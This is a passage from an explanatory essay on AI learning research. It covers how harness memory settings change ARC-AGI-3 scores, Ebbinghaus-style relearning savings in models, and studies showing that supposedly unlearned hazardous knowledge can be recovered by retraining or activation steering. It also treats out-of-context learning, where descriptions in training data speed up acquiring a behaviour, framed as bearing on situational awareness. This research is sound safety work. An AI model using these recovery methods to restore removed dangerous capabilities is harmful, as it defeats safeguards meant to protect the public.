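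The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 40 grids at most. People need around 50 actions to finish the sixth level of one public game, and at that pace the start of the level would have been dropped from a model's record before it reached the end.

OpenAI then switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text. News coverage compared this with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, but Opus got that score on the semi-private games. It is unclear whether the comparison favours GPT-5.6, since the technical report describes the public games as easier and ARC Prize's current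 testing policy describes them as harder.

ARC Prize now tests models in two setups. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it writes, while the "provider adapter" uses the model developer's own tools for keeping reasoning and summarising. The results for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
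|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model's weights were the same in every run. At low effort, changing only what the model could keep between moves raised its score by 80 points. Extra thinking made a large difference in the standard harness but almost none in the adapter, as one would expect if the model spent much of that thinking rediscovering what it had already worked out.

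Retained reasoning is probably not the whole explanation, though. With effort set to "none", there should be little private reasoning to keep, yet the adapter still added more than 60 points. Compaction may account for much of that, but ARC Prize gives no separate results for retained reasoning and compaction. Small differences in the table mean nothing because each score comes from a single run. But Astra scored 18 points higher in the standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, and it is unclear why.

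The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that people were comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6's 7.8, which came from the less favourable harness. That is a good objection to the comparison, but the headline goes too far, because Astra, the newer model, scored much higher in both setups. In the standard harness, it scored 62.7 per cent against GPT-5.6's 7.8. With reasoning kept, it scored over 98 per cent at most settings, while GPT-5.6 scored 38.3 on the public games.

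Which score to use depends on the comparison. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison with them. The standard harness tests more narrowly whether a model can learn and also write down what it learned in a form it can use later. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies because they all get the same interface. But that interface puts a company at a disadvantage if it has trained its models to rely on retained reasoning and its competitors have not.

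Some kinds of help from a harness would spoil the test. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. The technical report shows why harnesses built for the benchmark are a problem. Researchers at Duke University built one while looking at three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of another game, but on yet another the model scored zero with or without it. Much of the apparent fast learning in the first case had come from the people who designed the harness.

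Any measure of learning speed in a game therefore reflects both the model and its memory. A low score in the standard harness doesn't show that the model failed to learn from its moves, since it may have learned something and then lost it.

### How Astra played

Astra's notes suggest that it turned each game into a compact set of symbols and rules, which the spring models had failed to do. It used a notation that nobody had given it. In one game, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two mechanisms that it identified by colour number. In another, a single line recorded the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing.

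Before Astra, Opus 5 had already put games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize thought Astra's notes were unusually precise and dense. The notation may have helped Astra learn faster, or it may just be how a model writes once it has understood the game. Nobody has reported how Astra plays when it has to keep its notes in ordinary sentences.

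In a separate test, ARC Prize also let Astra write and run code. In a maze game, it began with a program for finding its way, added rules for combat and a model of the moving guards, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. Such checks guard against lucky wins like the one in ka59, and harness designers already required them of earlier models. One July entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* makes a model show that its proposed rules reproduce everything it has seen before it can make another move. Its designer reports a score of 99.9 per cent, but on the public games, which anyone can study in advance.

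### Did Astra learn faster than people?

At maximum effort with the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. These figures say more than the score, which hardly rewards a model for beating the baseline. (They come from the run that scored 98.6 per cent.)

The baseline also includes only people who completed the level, and most of the weaker players have dropped out by the later levels. The typical player Astra was beating was therefore better at the game than the typical person.

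Even so, fewer actions do not necessarily mean faster learning, because the count combines the moves spent finding out how a level works with those spent solving it. Suppose the shortest solution takes 20 moves. A person explores for 20 moves and then takes a roundabout route of 40, for a total of 60. A model explores for 20 moves and then follows the shortest route, for a total of 40. The model has used a third fewer actions but learned no faster. As some support for this, ARC Prize observes that once a leading model understands the mechanics, it generally carries out the solution about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize also estimates the shortest solution for each level. Someone could subtract that estimate from both counts, but the person's detours would still be counted as exploration.

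People also had less reason to save moves. They earned $5 for each game they completed in a 90-minute session, so trying a key was often faster than thinking about it. Astra's thinking between moves did not count against its score, but it was expensive. That run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### How far the result generalises

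This is still some of the best evidence that language models can learn something new quickly. The official games were private and contained no text, so there was no answer to remember. A player had to work out the aim as well as the rules, then adapt both as the levels changed. Knowing a lot about games was not enough, and it often misled the spring models. The result holds for more than one company's models, since Anthropic's and Google's also passed 97 per cent within about ten weeks.

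It is unclear how much Astra had already learned about games of this kind. All 135 games share the same grid, a few controls and a progression from a tutorial to harder levels, and 25 of them have been public since March. According to the technical report, a developer could train a model on large numbers of artificial lookalikes. That training would help the model choose useful actions from the start of each private game, so its low action count would partly reflect the earlier practice. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but outsiders can't rule it out.

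Games in a different format would help settle the question. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. This result eases the concern about format, but the game is a sequel, and the model had probably read a lot about the original.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and it stresses that the games are small and deterministic, with fixed goals. In a deterministic game, pressing a key once shows exactly what it does in that situation. In most work outside games, the same action can have different results, so a learner has to repeat its experiments to tell a rule from a coincidence. The ability to draw the right conclusion from a single move would help much less there.

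## Fast relearning as evidence of hidden knowledge

The games tested how fast a model learns rules it has never seen. Researchers can also measure how fast it relearns something it seems to have forgotten, which may show that some of the old knowledge is still there. The method comes from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published his memory experiments in 1885. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then measured how long it took to memorise them again. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, write his measure as

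savings = (L − Lₜ) ÷ L,

where L is the effort needed the first time and Lₜ is the effort needed after a delay of t. Suppose a model takes 400 training steps to learn a set of facts, later stops answering correctly, and then takes 100 steps to relearn them. The savings are (400 − 100) ÷ 400, or 75 per cent. If relearning took all 400 steps, the savings would be zero.

Savings shrink as the delay grows. In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (2015), Murre and Dros report that lists took about 31 repetitions to learn and 16 to relearn after 20 minutes, a saving of 47 per cent. After 31 days, the saving was only 4 per cent.

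### What a recall test misses

A recall test doesn't separate a weakened memory from no memory at all, because the answer is wrong in both cases. Suppose a correct answer requires a memory strength of 100 units and each training step adds a quarter of a unit. If forgetting lowers the strength from 100 to 75, the model fails the test, and so does a model that never learned the fact. But the first model needs only 100 more steps to answer correctly, while the second needs 400. In the 1970s, psychologists found this faster relearning, called savings, even for items that people could neither recall nor recognise.

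Murre and Chessa prove that if every learning step adds the same amount of strength to a memory, savings equal the fraction of the original strength that remains, however strong the memory was at first. Ebbinghaus's own data fit this assumption very well. Language models often learn less evenly. On the invented languages, their scores stayed low for thousands of tokens and then climbed. Savings of 75 per cent therefore don't mean that a model kept three quarters of its knowledge.

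Relearning can also be faster for reasons unrelated to the forgotten material. People get better at memorising nonsense syllables with practice, so Ebbinghaus practised for a long time before he began his experiments. *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures* (Groninger and Groninger, 1980) controlled for this kind of effect. People learned 20 pairs of numbers and nouns. Two to four weeks later, they relearned some of the pairs they could no longer retrieve and learned new pairs made by recombining the old numbers and nouns. Both kinds of pair were made of familiar items, so faster learning of the unchanged pairs would have to come from memory of the pairing itself.

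### A forgotten first language

People can retain traces of a language they no longer know. *Phonological Feature Abstraction Before 6 Months* describes experiments with Dutch speakers adopted from Korea at three to five months old. At about age 30, with no contact with Korean since their adoption, they learned faster than other Dutch speakers to identify three Korean consonants that Dutch lacks. These experiments can't show whether the traces last because infant brains are especially malleable or because any learning system would keep them.

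*Lost but not erased*, published in August 2026, tested the second possibility with speech recognition models, whose capacity to learn does not change with age. In one case, the researchers trained a model on German for 8,400 updates and then switched abruptly to French. Within 4,000 more updates, its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German transcript fell to 25.9 per cent. It scored 25.4 per cent with scrambled input in place of the audio, so by this test the model had lost its German.

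The researchers then trained the model on German again and counted the steps it took to reach 70 per cent accuracy. It needed 14.3 per cent fewer steps than a model that had learned only French, and 12.8 per cent fewer than one that had learned English before French. These figures imply that learning English first reduced the steps by only about 2 per cent, so most of the advantage came from the early German training.

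Ebbinghaus compared relearning with first-time learning. Doing the same here would have exaggerated the effect, because earlier speech training evidently helps with a new language too. When the German model switched to French, which was new to it, it reached 80 per cent accuracy in 30 per cent fewer updates than a model trained on French from scratch.

To locate the trace, the researchers exchanged groups of layers between the German-first model and the French-only one, then compared how fast the two learned German. The difference in speed was smallest after they exchanged the earliest layers, which process features of sound more basic than consonants and vowels. This suggests that the German-first model had kept ways of processing German sounds, but it is little evidence of a hidden German vocabulary.

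Relearning also distinguished the models better than comparing their internal representations directly did. The German-first model's early layers resembled those of a German-only model more than chance would predict, but so did the English-first model's, and the margins of error overlapped. The resemblance could therefore have reflected what German and English have in common.

### Savings for a single fact

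In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) applied a similar control to individual facts in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The facts were about invented things, so the model could not have known them already. Each fact appeared in three training histories, as in this example.

| History | First kind of statement | Second kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
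| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |
| Control | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha | Dalooq's element is zoridium |
| Wrong | Myrorak's element is queltrium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |

The control history contains the name and the answer but never connects them. The wrong history trains the model to answer the same question with a different answer. Zhou then trained all the models on the same stream of other new facts, which made them partly forget the earlier ones. Finally, Zhou taught them that Myrorak's element is zoridium.

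Models learned the fact faster if they had learned it before. They needed about 0.7 fewer updates than with the control history to reach a 90 per cent probability for the right answer out of eight options. That reduction is about 18 per cent of the nearly four updates needed to learn an entirely new fact. The wrong history gave no advantage over the control, so practice with the question doesn't seem to explain the faster relearning. However, the competing answer may have slowed relearning and hidden a small benefit from practice.

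The forgetting was only partial. Before relearning began, the odds a model gave the right answer were still about one and a half times as high with the learned history as with the control. The advantage in relearning remained after Zhou adjusted for this head start. A harsher procedure removed nearly all of the head start, but it also wrecked the models' general ability to predict text, so their relearning speed would not have been evidence of savings. The experiment therefore shows savings for weakened facts in one small model, but can't show whether savings persist when the model's answers no longer carry any trace of the facts.

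Savings also stayed roughly constant during a part of training when the head start shrank and then grew again. So how much a model appeared to have forgotten poorly predicted how fast it would relearn.

### Removed or only hidden

The difference matters for unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to make a biological weapon, without retraining it from scratch. If the knowledge is only hidden, someone with access to the weights may be able to recover it. Deeb and Roger (2024) argue in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that relearning time alone can't show whether knowledge was hidden or removed, because it lacks a reliable baseline. If an unlearned model answers correctly again after 50 steps of training on the facts it was meant to forget, the training may have uncovered the old answers or taught them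 again.

They avoid this problem by splitting the removed facts at random into two groups, T and V, then retraining the model on T and testing it on V. They choose facts so that knowing one gives practically no help in guessing another. Learning that Juan Carlos became King of Spain in 1975, for example, doesn't help the model guess when Pac-Man came out. If retraining on T makes the model answer questions about V correctly, it can't have learned those answers from T, so they must already have been in its weights.

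The result is a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T.

If the original model gets 80 per cent of V right and the unlearned model gets 72 per cent, the recovery rate is 90 per cent. Because the original model is retrained too, both models benefit from practice with the question format.

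Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. One raises the model's error on the unwanted facts while keeping it low on other text, another (RMU) disrupts the model's internal activity when those facts come up, and the third trains the model on wrong answers. For facts from pretraining, including historical dates and answers to questions about cybersecurity and biology, recovery rates were at least 88 per cent with every method, so most of the information was still in the model.

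The result was different for randomly generated birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery was still high after RMU, but below 35 per cent after the other two methods. That is close to the recovery rate expected of a model with no knowledge of the birthdays, because guessing on the four-option questions gets 25 per cent right. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2 per cent after retraining on T. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes than pretraining, and that these shallower changes are easier to reverse. Tests that teach a model facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is for dangerous knowledge from pretraining.

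The birthday result also shows that the outcome depends heavily on the choice of facts. In an earlier version of the experiment, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information. After the researchers removed the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered it with two of the methods.

A high recovery rate is better evidence that a model retains knowledge than a low rate is that the knowledge is gone. To check the method, Deeb and Roger hid some birthdays in a model by teaching them to the first half of its layers and then training only the second half to suppress them. Retraining raised accuracy from 35 to 83 per cent, so the method can find facts that are known to be there. But it might miss facts that a model had hidden in different places, since uncovering one would not help uncover the others.

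Slow relearning can also mislead, because some methods aim to make fine-tuning difficult. Deeb and Roger tested one called RepNoise by trying many learning rates and training lengths. With the right settings, the protected model did as well as the original after the same kind of retraining. If they had tried only one learning rate, they might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

### The same answers at different speeds

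Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that two models can give almost identical answers and still relearn at different speeds. They trained one small network on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then used distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's outputs, to make the bilingual network nearly match the English-only one on both English and Korean text. They also distilled the English-only network into a third network that started from random weights.

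All three networks now behaved like one that had never seen Korean. But when Lee and colleagues trained them on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual network learned it much faster than the other two. The third network learned about as slowly as the English-only one it had imitated. The pattern held at every learning rate they tried, and also when they replaced Korean with multiplication and division.

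To try to make unlearning last, Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning methods to a model and then distilled it into a new network, which learned from the model's outputs but did not inherit its weights. For comparison, they trained a model from scratch on data without the unwanted material. The models that had only been unlearned relearned this material quickly, while the distilled ones relearned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the model trained from scratch. Distillation after the unlearning method RMU was less effective in the arithmetic test, probably because the unlearning had worked poorly there.

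Distilling into a fresh network takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights with noise and repairing them by distillation. More damage slowed relearning further but required more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as the fully retrained model did, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. The method also slowed relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, but lowered its score on a general knowledge test by about 5 per cent.

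These experiments are strong evidence that the weights retain something that doesn't show in the outputs, but they don't establish what it is. The bilingual network had trained on twice as much text as the English-only one, and no control had learned a different second language, as in the speech study. The bilingual network might have relearned Korean quickly because it retained some knowledge of Korean, or partly because its wider training had made it better at learning languages. The distinction hardly matters for preventing misuse, because the ability comes back quickly either way.

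*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found a similar pattern in small networks whose workings researchers could inspect. With two common erasure methods, the erased concept came back when the researchers trained the network only on other concepts. After erasure by distillation, the concept was hard to bring back even when the training data included it.

### The wording of the retraining text

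The main objection to measuring stored knowledge by how fast it recovers is that the speed depends heavily on the retraining text. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forget ten fictitious authors and then tested whether it would give their full names. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about different authors' full names, worded almost the same as the test questions. The first set scored 0.23 for similarity to the test questions and the second 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means identical wording.

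Training on the similarly worded questions restored the forgotten names much better than training on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, the similarly worded questions restored names within a few updates, while the questions about the same authors restored none, even though many of them contained the authors' full names.

Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had mostly suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers, such as "The full name of the author is", and had affected the names less. Retraining on similar sentences restored the phrasing, and the model then produced the names again. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, even 20 paragraphs of dummy Latin restored forgotten answers about as well as passages about Harry Potter, when the model trained on each text for the same number of steps.

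A control shows that the names were still in the weights. Yoon and colleagues retrained a model whose fine-tuning had never included the ten authors on both retraining sets, and it produced none of their names in 47 steps. The similar wording had therefore helped the unlearned model recover names it still stored. But the speed of recovery does not measure how much a model has stored, because the same model recovered quickly with one text and not at all with another. Speed also depended on the retraining method, since changing a small set of added weights restored names faster than changing all the model's weights.

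Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the questions before unlearning so that the model could not simply suppress one stock phrase. With this change, similarly worded text no longer brought the names back after 50 unlearning steps. Either the names were gone or this text could no longer uncover them.

Recovering the facts without any retraining also rules out new learning. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, compared a model's internal activity before and after unlearning, then used the difference to push the unlearned model's activity back towards its original state as it answered. This restored about half of the removed facts in one model and 90 per cent in another, without changing the weights.

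Methods that try to read knowledge from a model's internal activity give less consistent results. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues mathematically that unlearning can stop a model's output stage from expressing information that its internal representations still hold. But *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) found that, after RMU and another unlearning method, its internal measure was no higher for removed items than for items the model had never known, though it acknowledges that light fine-tuning can still recover some of the removed items. Deeb and Roger point out that such measures detect information in a model's activity and can miss information that is only in its weights. Recovery by retraining is therefore the more sensitive test in this case.

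### Related knowledge, better features and reinvention

A model that never saw the removed facts can sometimes still give the right answers. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) tested a model trained on the same collection of fictitious authors but without the facts to be removed. The model still answered a considerable share of the questions about those facts correctly, probably because the remaining authors were so similar. This is compatible with the score of zero in Yoon and colleagues' control, because they counted only exact full names, which are much harder to guess. Testing facts that nobody could guess guards against mistaking a good guess for a memory, and so does comparing the results with those of a model that never saw the facts.

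Fast relearning can also come from better features, because training on one task can help a network learn other tasks faster. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) trained networks on a series of visual tasks and retrained them on the earlier ones along the way. Each task took less effort to relearn the more often the network had trained on it, as expected from savings. But from the third task on, new tasks also became easier to learn, so part of the speed-up in relearning could have come from features useful for all the tasks. The speech study and Zhou's experiment both had controls for this.

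Skills are harder to test than facts, and Deeb and Roger say their method does not cover them because a skill such as programming is hard to divide into parts that reveal nothing about one another. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) made three models unlearn 20 well-known algorithms and then gave them problems that required those algorithms. At least one model recovered 11 of the 20 without hints. Unlearning may have left some of the knowledge in place, or the models may have worked the algorithms out again from what they knew of programming and mathematics.

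Some of the recoveries went beyond a return to earlier performance. With detailed hints, versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct that had unlearned an algorithm for unscrambling text could produce it in 37.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 0.8 per cent for the original model given the same hints. The original had presumably encountered the algorithm in training, so to tell memory from reinvention, researchers would need a model of similar ability whose training had never included it. Lee and colleagues could build such a model for multiplication because their networks were small, but doing so for a large model would mean filtering the training data and repeating all of pretraining.

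## How facts absorbed in training affect later learning

The relearning experiments measured how fast a model recovers something it had once learned. A model may also have been trained on descriptions of a behaviour without being trained to perform it. Suppose a model's training data includes the statement that a certain chatbot always answers in German, and the model's developers later begin to reward German answers. The model might pick up the habit sooner than one trained without that description. Someone who saw only the two learning curves could mistake this for a difference in general learning ability.

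### The Pangolin experiment

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues tested whether a written description alone can change what a model does. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots and checked by hand that none of the descriptions showed a chatbot doing its task. Then they prompted the model with an English question and the name Pangolin, without mentioning German. The model passed if it answered in German.

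Simple repetition did not work. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6 per cent across the seven chatbots, compared with 2 per cent before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the score rose to 17 per cent. The number of exposures was the same in both cases, so a learning curve plotted against exposures would not show that the improvement came from the number of different wordings.

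It is unclear why paraphrases help, but it may be partly because they change the word order. Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" does not become more likely to give his name after "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". A fact learned in one direction may therefore not help with a task that needs it in the other.

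Larger models did better in both the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families when the training also included examples of three other chatbots performing their tasks. Even the smallest models could learn to recall the descriptions, but they were worse at acting on them. Larger models also needed less data to learn either skill. Part of their advantage came from being better at the tasks themselves, since small models did worse even with the description in the prompt.

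A follow-up with davinci-002, a similar OpenAI model, found that the original scoring was lenient because it counted an answer as correct even if the model first stated the task, for example by naming the calling code before giving the number. Rejecting such answers halved the score from 34 to 17 per cent, although adding a few examples of the expected format to the prompt raised it again. Results also varied from 32 to 50 per cent with the wording of the prompt in otherwise identical tests. The model at first failed completely at answering in German and reached 20 per cent only after training on more inventive paraphrases.

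The follow-up also tested tasks that are unlikely to appear in pretraining data in that form, such as replying to any number with a much larger one, or giving an object's shape if its name is in capitals and its colour otherwise. The model clearly improved on only two of the new tasks, probably the easiest. GPT-3 could already answer in German, so the description only had to connect a name to an existing ability. Training on a description helped much less when the model also had to construct the behaviour from it.

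One reader objected online that the Pangolin experiment shows only that a model can learn about a character and then imitate it, which doesn't require the model to believe it is the character or to have any sense of self. The researchers agreed. They had tested out-of-context reasoning as a possible ingredient of situational awareness, and asking a model to play several chatbots with other identities would be a poor way to test its sense of itself. The prompt also supplied the chatbot's name, so the model never had to work out which description applied.

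### Learning to be Axolotl

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) removed the name from the prompt and measured learning speed directly. Abduction means reasoning from an observation to its most likely explanation, for instance from a wet lawn to rain. They asked whether a model trained on descriptions of several chatbots could tell which chatbot had produced given examples of behaviour, and whether that training made the behaviour easier to learn.

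They kept Pangolin and Albatross and added Axolotl, a chatbot that uses words beginning with vowels. This behaviour comes in degrees, so they could teach it gradually. They first fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on questions and answers that described the three chatbots, then trained it in seven rounds on replies to yes-or-no questions. In the first round, 30 to 40 per cent of the words in each reply began with a vowel, and the share rose by ten percentage points each round until it exceeded 90 per cent. No reply mentioned Axolotl or described the rule. A control copy of GPT-4o went through the same seven rounds without first being fine-tuned on the descriptions.

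After four rounds, about half the words in the first model's own replies began with a vowel. The control needed all seven rounds to reach that level.

| | Model that read the descriptions | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds needed | 4 | 7 |
| Example replies seen | 200 | 350 |
| Words beginning with a vowel in the last round's examples | 60–70% | over 90% |
| Descriptions read beforehand | at least 300 | none |

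The first model needed 43 per cent fewer examples of the behaviour than the control. If the descriptions are counted too, it needed at least 500 training items, against the control's 350. These two counts correspond to the weak and strong transfer conventions described earlier. The first count matters more to a developer who wants to know how quickly a finished model will pick up a bad habit, because that model has already been trained on the descriptions.

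Each round, however, used more extreme examples than the last, and the control reached 50 per cent only after training on replies made up almost entirely of words beginning with vowels. The experiment therefore can't show how many rounds either model would have needed if the examples had stayed the same. The difference between the two models also wasn't significant until the fourth round, after which the model that had read the descriptions stayed ahead.

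### Did the model work out which chatbot it was?

Imran and colleagues suggest that the model inferred from the examples that it was supposed to be Axolotl, then used what it had read. To check, they asked the model after each round for its name and how it behaved. At first it named Axolotl more often than it had before the rounds began, but these answers peaked after the second round and then mostly declined. From the third round onward, it named Axolotl more often than it named either of the other chatbots. By the sixth round, it gave the name Axolotl less often than it had at the start, although its behaviour had become much more like Axolotl's.

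The decline might be catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned before. The model could have used the description early on, then lost the name once its behaviour no longer depended on it. But the timing gives this account little support, because the gap in behaviour opened only after the decline had begun.

The name also complicates the test. All the words in "I am Axolotl" begin with vowels, so training on the behaviour could make that answer more likely than "I am Pangolin" even if the model inferred nothing. But "I am Albatross" fits the pattern equally well, and the model gave that name less often than Axolotl.

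An experiment with examples in the prompt gave only limited support. GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 per cent of the time after seeing one or more German replies, but it also did so 49 per cent of the time with no examples. Much of the result therefore came from a strong prior for that name. Examples of Axolotl's replies made the model less likely to call itself Axolotl, and it also failed to identify Albatross. Its failure to identify Axolotl from examples in the prompt makes it less plausible that it did so during training.

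The control model is a bigger problem because it had no fine-tuning before the seven rounds. The first model had already trained on hundreds of short answers of similar length, which Imran and colleagues acknowledge biased it towards short replies. It is easier to use only words beginning with vowels in a four-word reply than in a forty-word one. The extra training could also have affected the result in other ways that don't involve knowing anything about Axolotl.

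The speed test also covered only one invented chatbot. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, showed no significant benefit from training on the descriptions. Imran and colleagues suspect that the effect requires a larger model, but two models are too few to establish that. The result is a plausible first sign that training on descriptions of a behaviour can speed up learning it, but the cause is still unknown.

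### A better control

Berglund and colleagues had already run an experiment with a better control. They fine-tuned two copies of LLaMA-7B on descriptions of chatbots, but left the descriptions of one chatbot, Pangolin, out of the second copy's training data. The two datasets differed by less than 10 per cent, so both copies were trained on very similar text.

They then trained both copies by reinforcement learning to write film reviews. Each review received up to one point for being positive and ten more for being in German. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. After 500 training steps, the copy previously trained on text about Pangolin answered in German 88 per cent of the time and received an average reward of 9.16. The other copy wrote increasingly positive English reviews, averaged 0.95 and never received the larger reward. These figures are averages over 50 runs, so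 the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The first copy may have learned so much faster because it produced German more often at the start, not because it learned better from rewards. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses that a model produces. Suppose the first copy initially answers in German once in 50 replies, and the second once in a million. In 1,000 replies, the first would answer in German about 20 times and the second almost certainly never. Only the first would then be rewarded for German, even if both copies would respond to any reward in the same way. In the terms used earlier, the description would have changed the prior but not the update.

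After this training, the first copy tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The description had helped it find the behaviour, but the behaviour no longer depended on the description. Something similar could explain why GPT-4o stopped calling itself Axolotl while getting better at acting like Axolotl. In that experiment, a control group trained on the same number of equally short descriptions of other chatbots would show whether GPT-4o learned faster because it knew about Axolotl. A third group could train on descriptions of the vowel rule that don't mention a chatbot. If that group learned just as fast, the benefit would come from knowing the rule, and the model would not have needed to work out who it was.

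### Learning which text to trust

A training set contains many claims about AI systems, some of them false or out of date. How much a claim affects later learning may depend on whether similar claims have been reliable before. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks*, tested this by teaching a model to associate a meaningless tag with truth. They later renamed the effect implicit meta-learning, which means learning how to learn without explicit instruction.

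They began with questions about 4,000 famous people, such as when Cleopatra was born, and replaced each name with a random string of characters, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Separate training documents defined the strings, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag. In the first stage, definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers about the same string, while definitions with a second tag always contradicted them. Definitions and questions never appeared in the same document, so the model could learn which tag was reliable only by connecting information across documents.

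In the second stage, the model, a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion weights, read definitions of new strings, with no questions about them. All of these definitions were correct, and half carried each tag. The model then answered questions about the new strings, and did better on those whose definitions carried the tag that had been reliable in the first stage. The tags had no meaning before that stage, so the model had learned from it to make more use of definitions with the reliable tag.

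The model's training error was practically the same for both kinds of definition, so by the usual measure it had learned them equally well and equally fast. The difference appeared only when it had to use the definitions to answer questions. A model's learning curve on a text can therefore be a poor predictor of how much it will later rely on the text's content.

The effect grew as the tag became a more reliable sign of truth, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found it in image classifiers and in language models without pretraining. It disappeared with some word orders, especially when the random string came after the person's name, which is another case of models using facts in only one direction. They propose two explanations, one based on how networks store and retrieve knowledge and the other on a tendency of the training algorithm to favour weight changes that help with several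 examples at once.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar preference using two fictitious news sources that disagreed about what chatbots do. When one source had correctly described 75 per cent of the other chatbots, GPT-3 gave that source's description of a new chatbot 92 per cent of the time. This test only required the model to recall the description, and early attempts to test whether it would also act on the more reliable source's description were inconclusive.

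These results complicate any comparison of learning speed between models trained on the same facts. A model may learn a related behaviour faster if a fact appeared in training documents that resemble reliable sources than if it appeared in documents that resemble unreliable ones. Counting the documents or checking for contamination would not explain the difference.

### Rules that no document contains

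The Pangolin and Axolotl descriptions stated the relevant rule outright. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether a model could learn a fact that its training data only implied. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and an unnamed city labelled City 50337. No single distance identifies the city, but together they show that it is Paris. After training, the model could say that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about its food, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning.

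Another test used simple functions, such as adding 14 to a number or multiplying it by 3 and adding 2. The model saw only individual inputs and outputs, with a random string as the function's name. It could then often write the function as a line of code, work backwards from an output to an input, or combine the function with another. In a third test, it learned from more than 100 separate coin flips whether the coin was biased.

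The researchers also put the same training documents in GPT-3.5's prompt. It did substantially worse than after fine-tuning, contrary to the usual expectation that models learn more efficiently from a prompt. The comparison doesn't measure learning speed, because it doesn't show how performance improved with each added document. On the tasks given to both models, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning.

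The ability was unreliable. The model failed to learn some functions, and it was much better at predicting new outputs than at stating the rule. Across models and functions, accuracy at defining a function correlated at only about 0.16 with accuracy on inputs outside the training range, even though a model that knows the rule can use it to calculate outputs. An experimenter who measured learning speed by predictions could thus reach a different conclusion from one who asked the model to explain the rule.

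In the most difficult version, each training document used one of two functions, and nothing in the text named the functions or revealed that there were two. The model did poorly but still picked the right functions from a list more often than chance. It could also answer questions about how many functions there were. So the effect can occur even when the model has no name to attach what it learns to.

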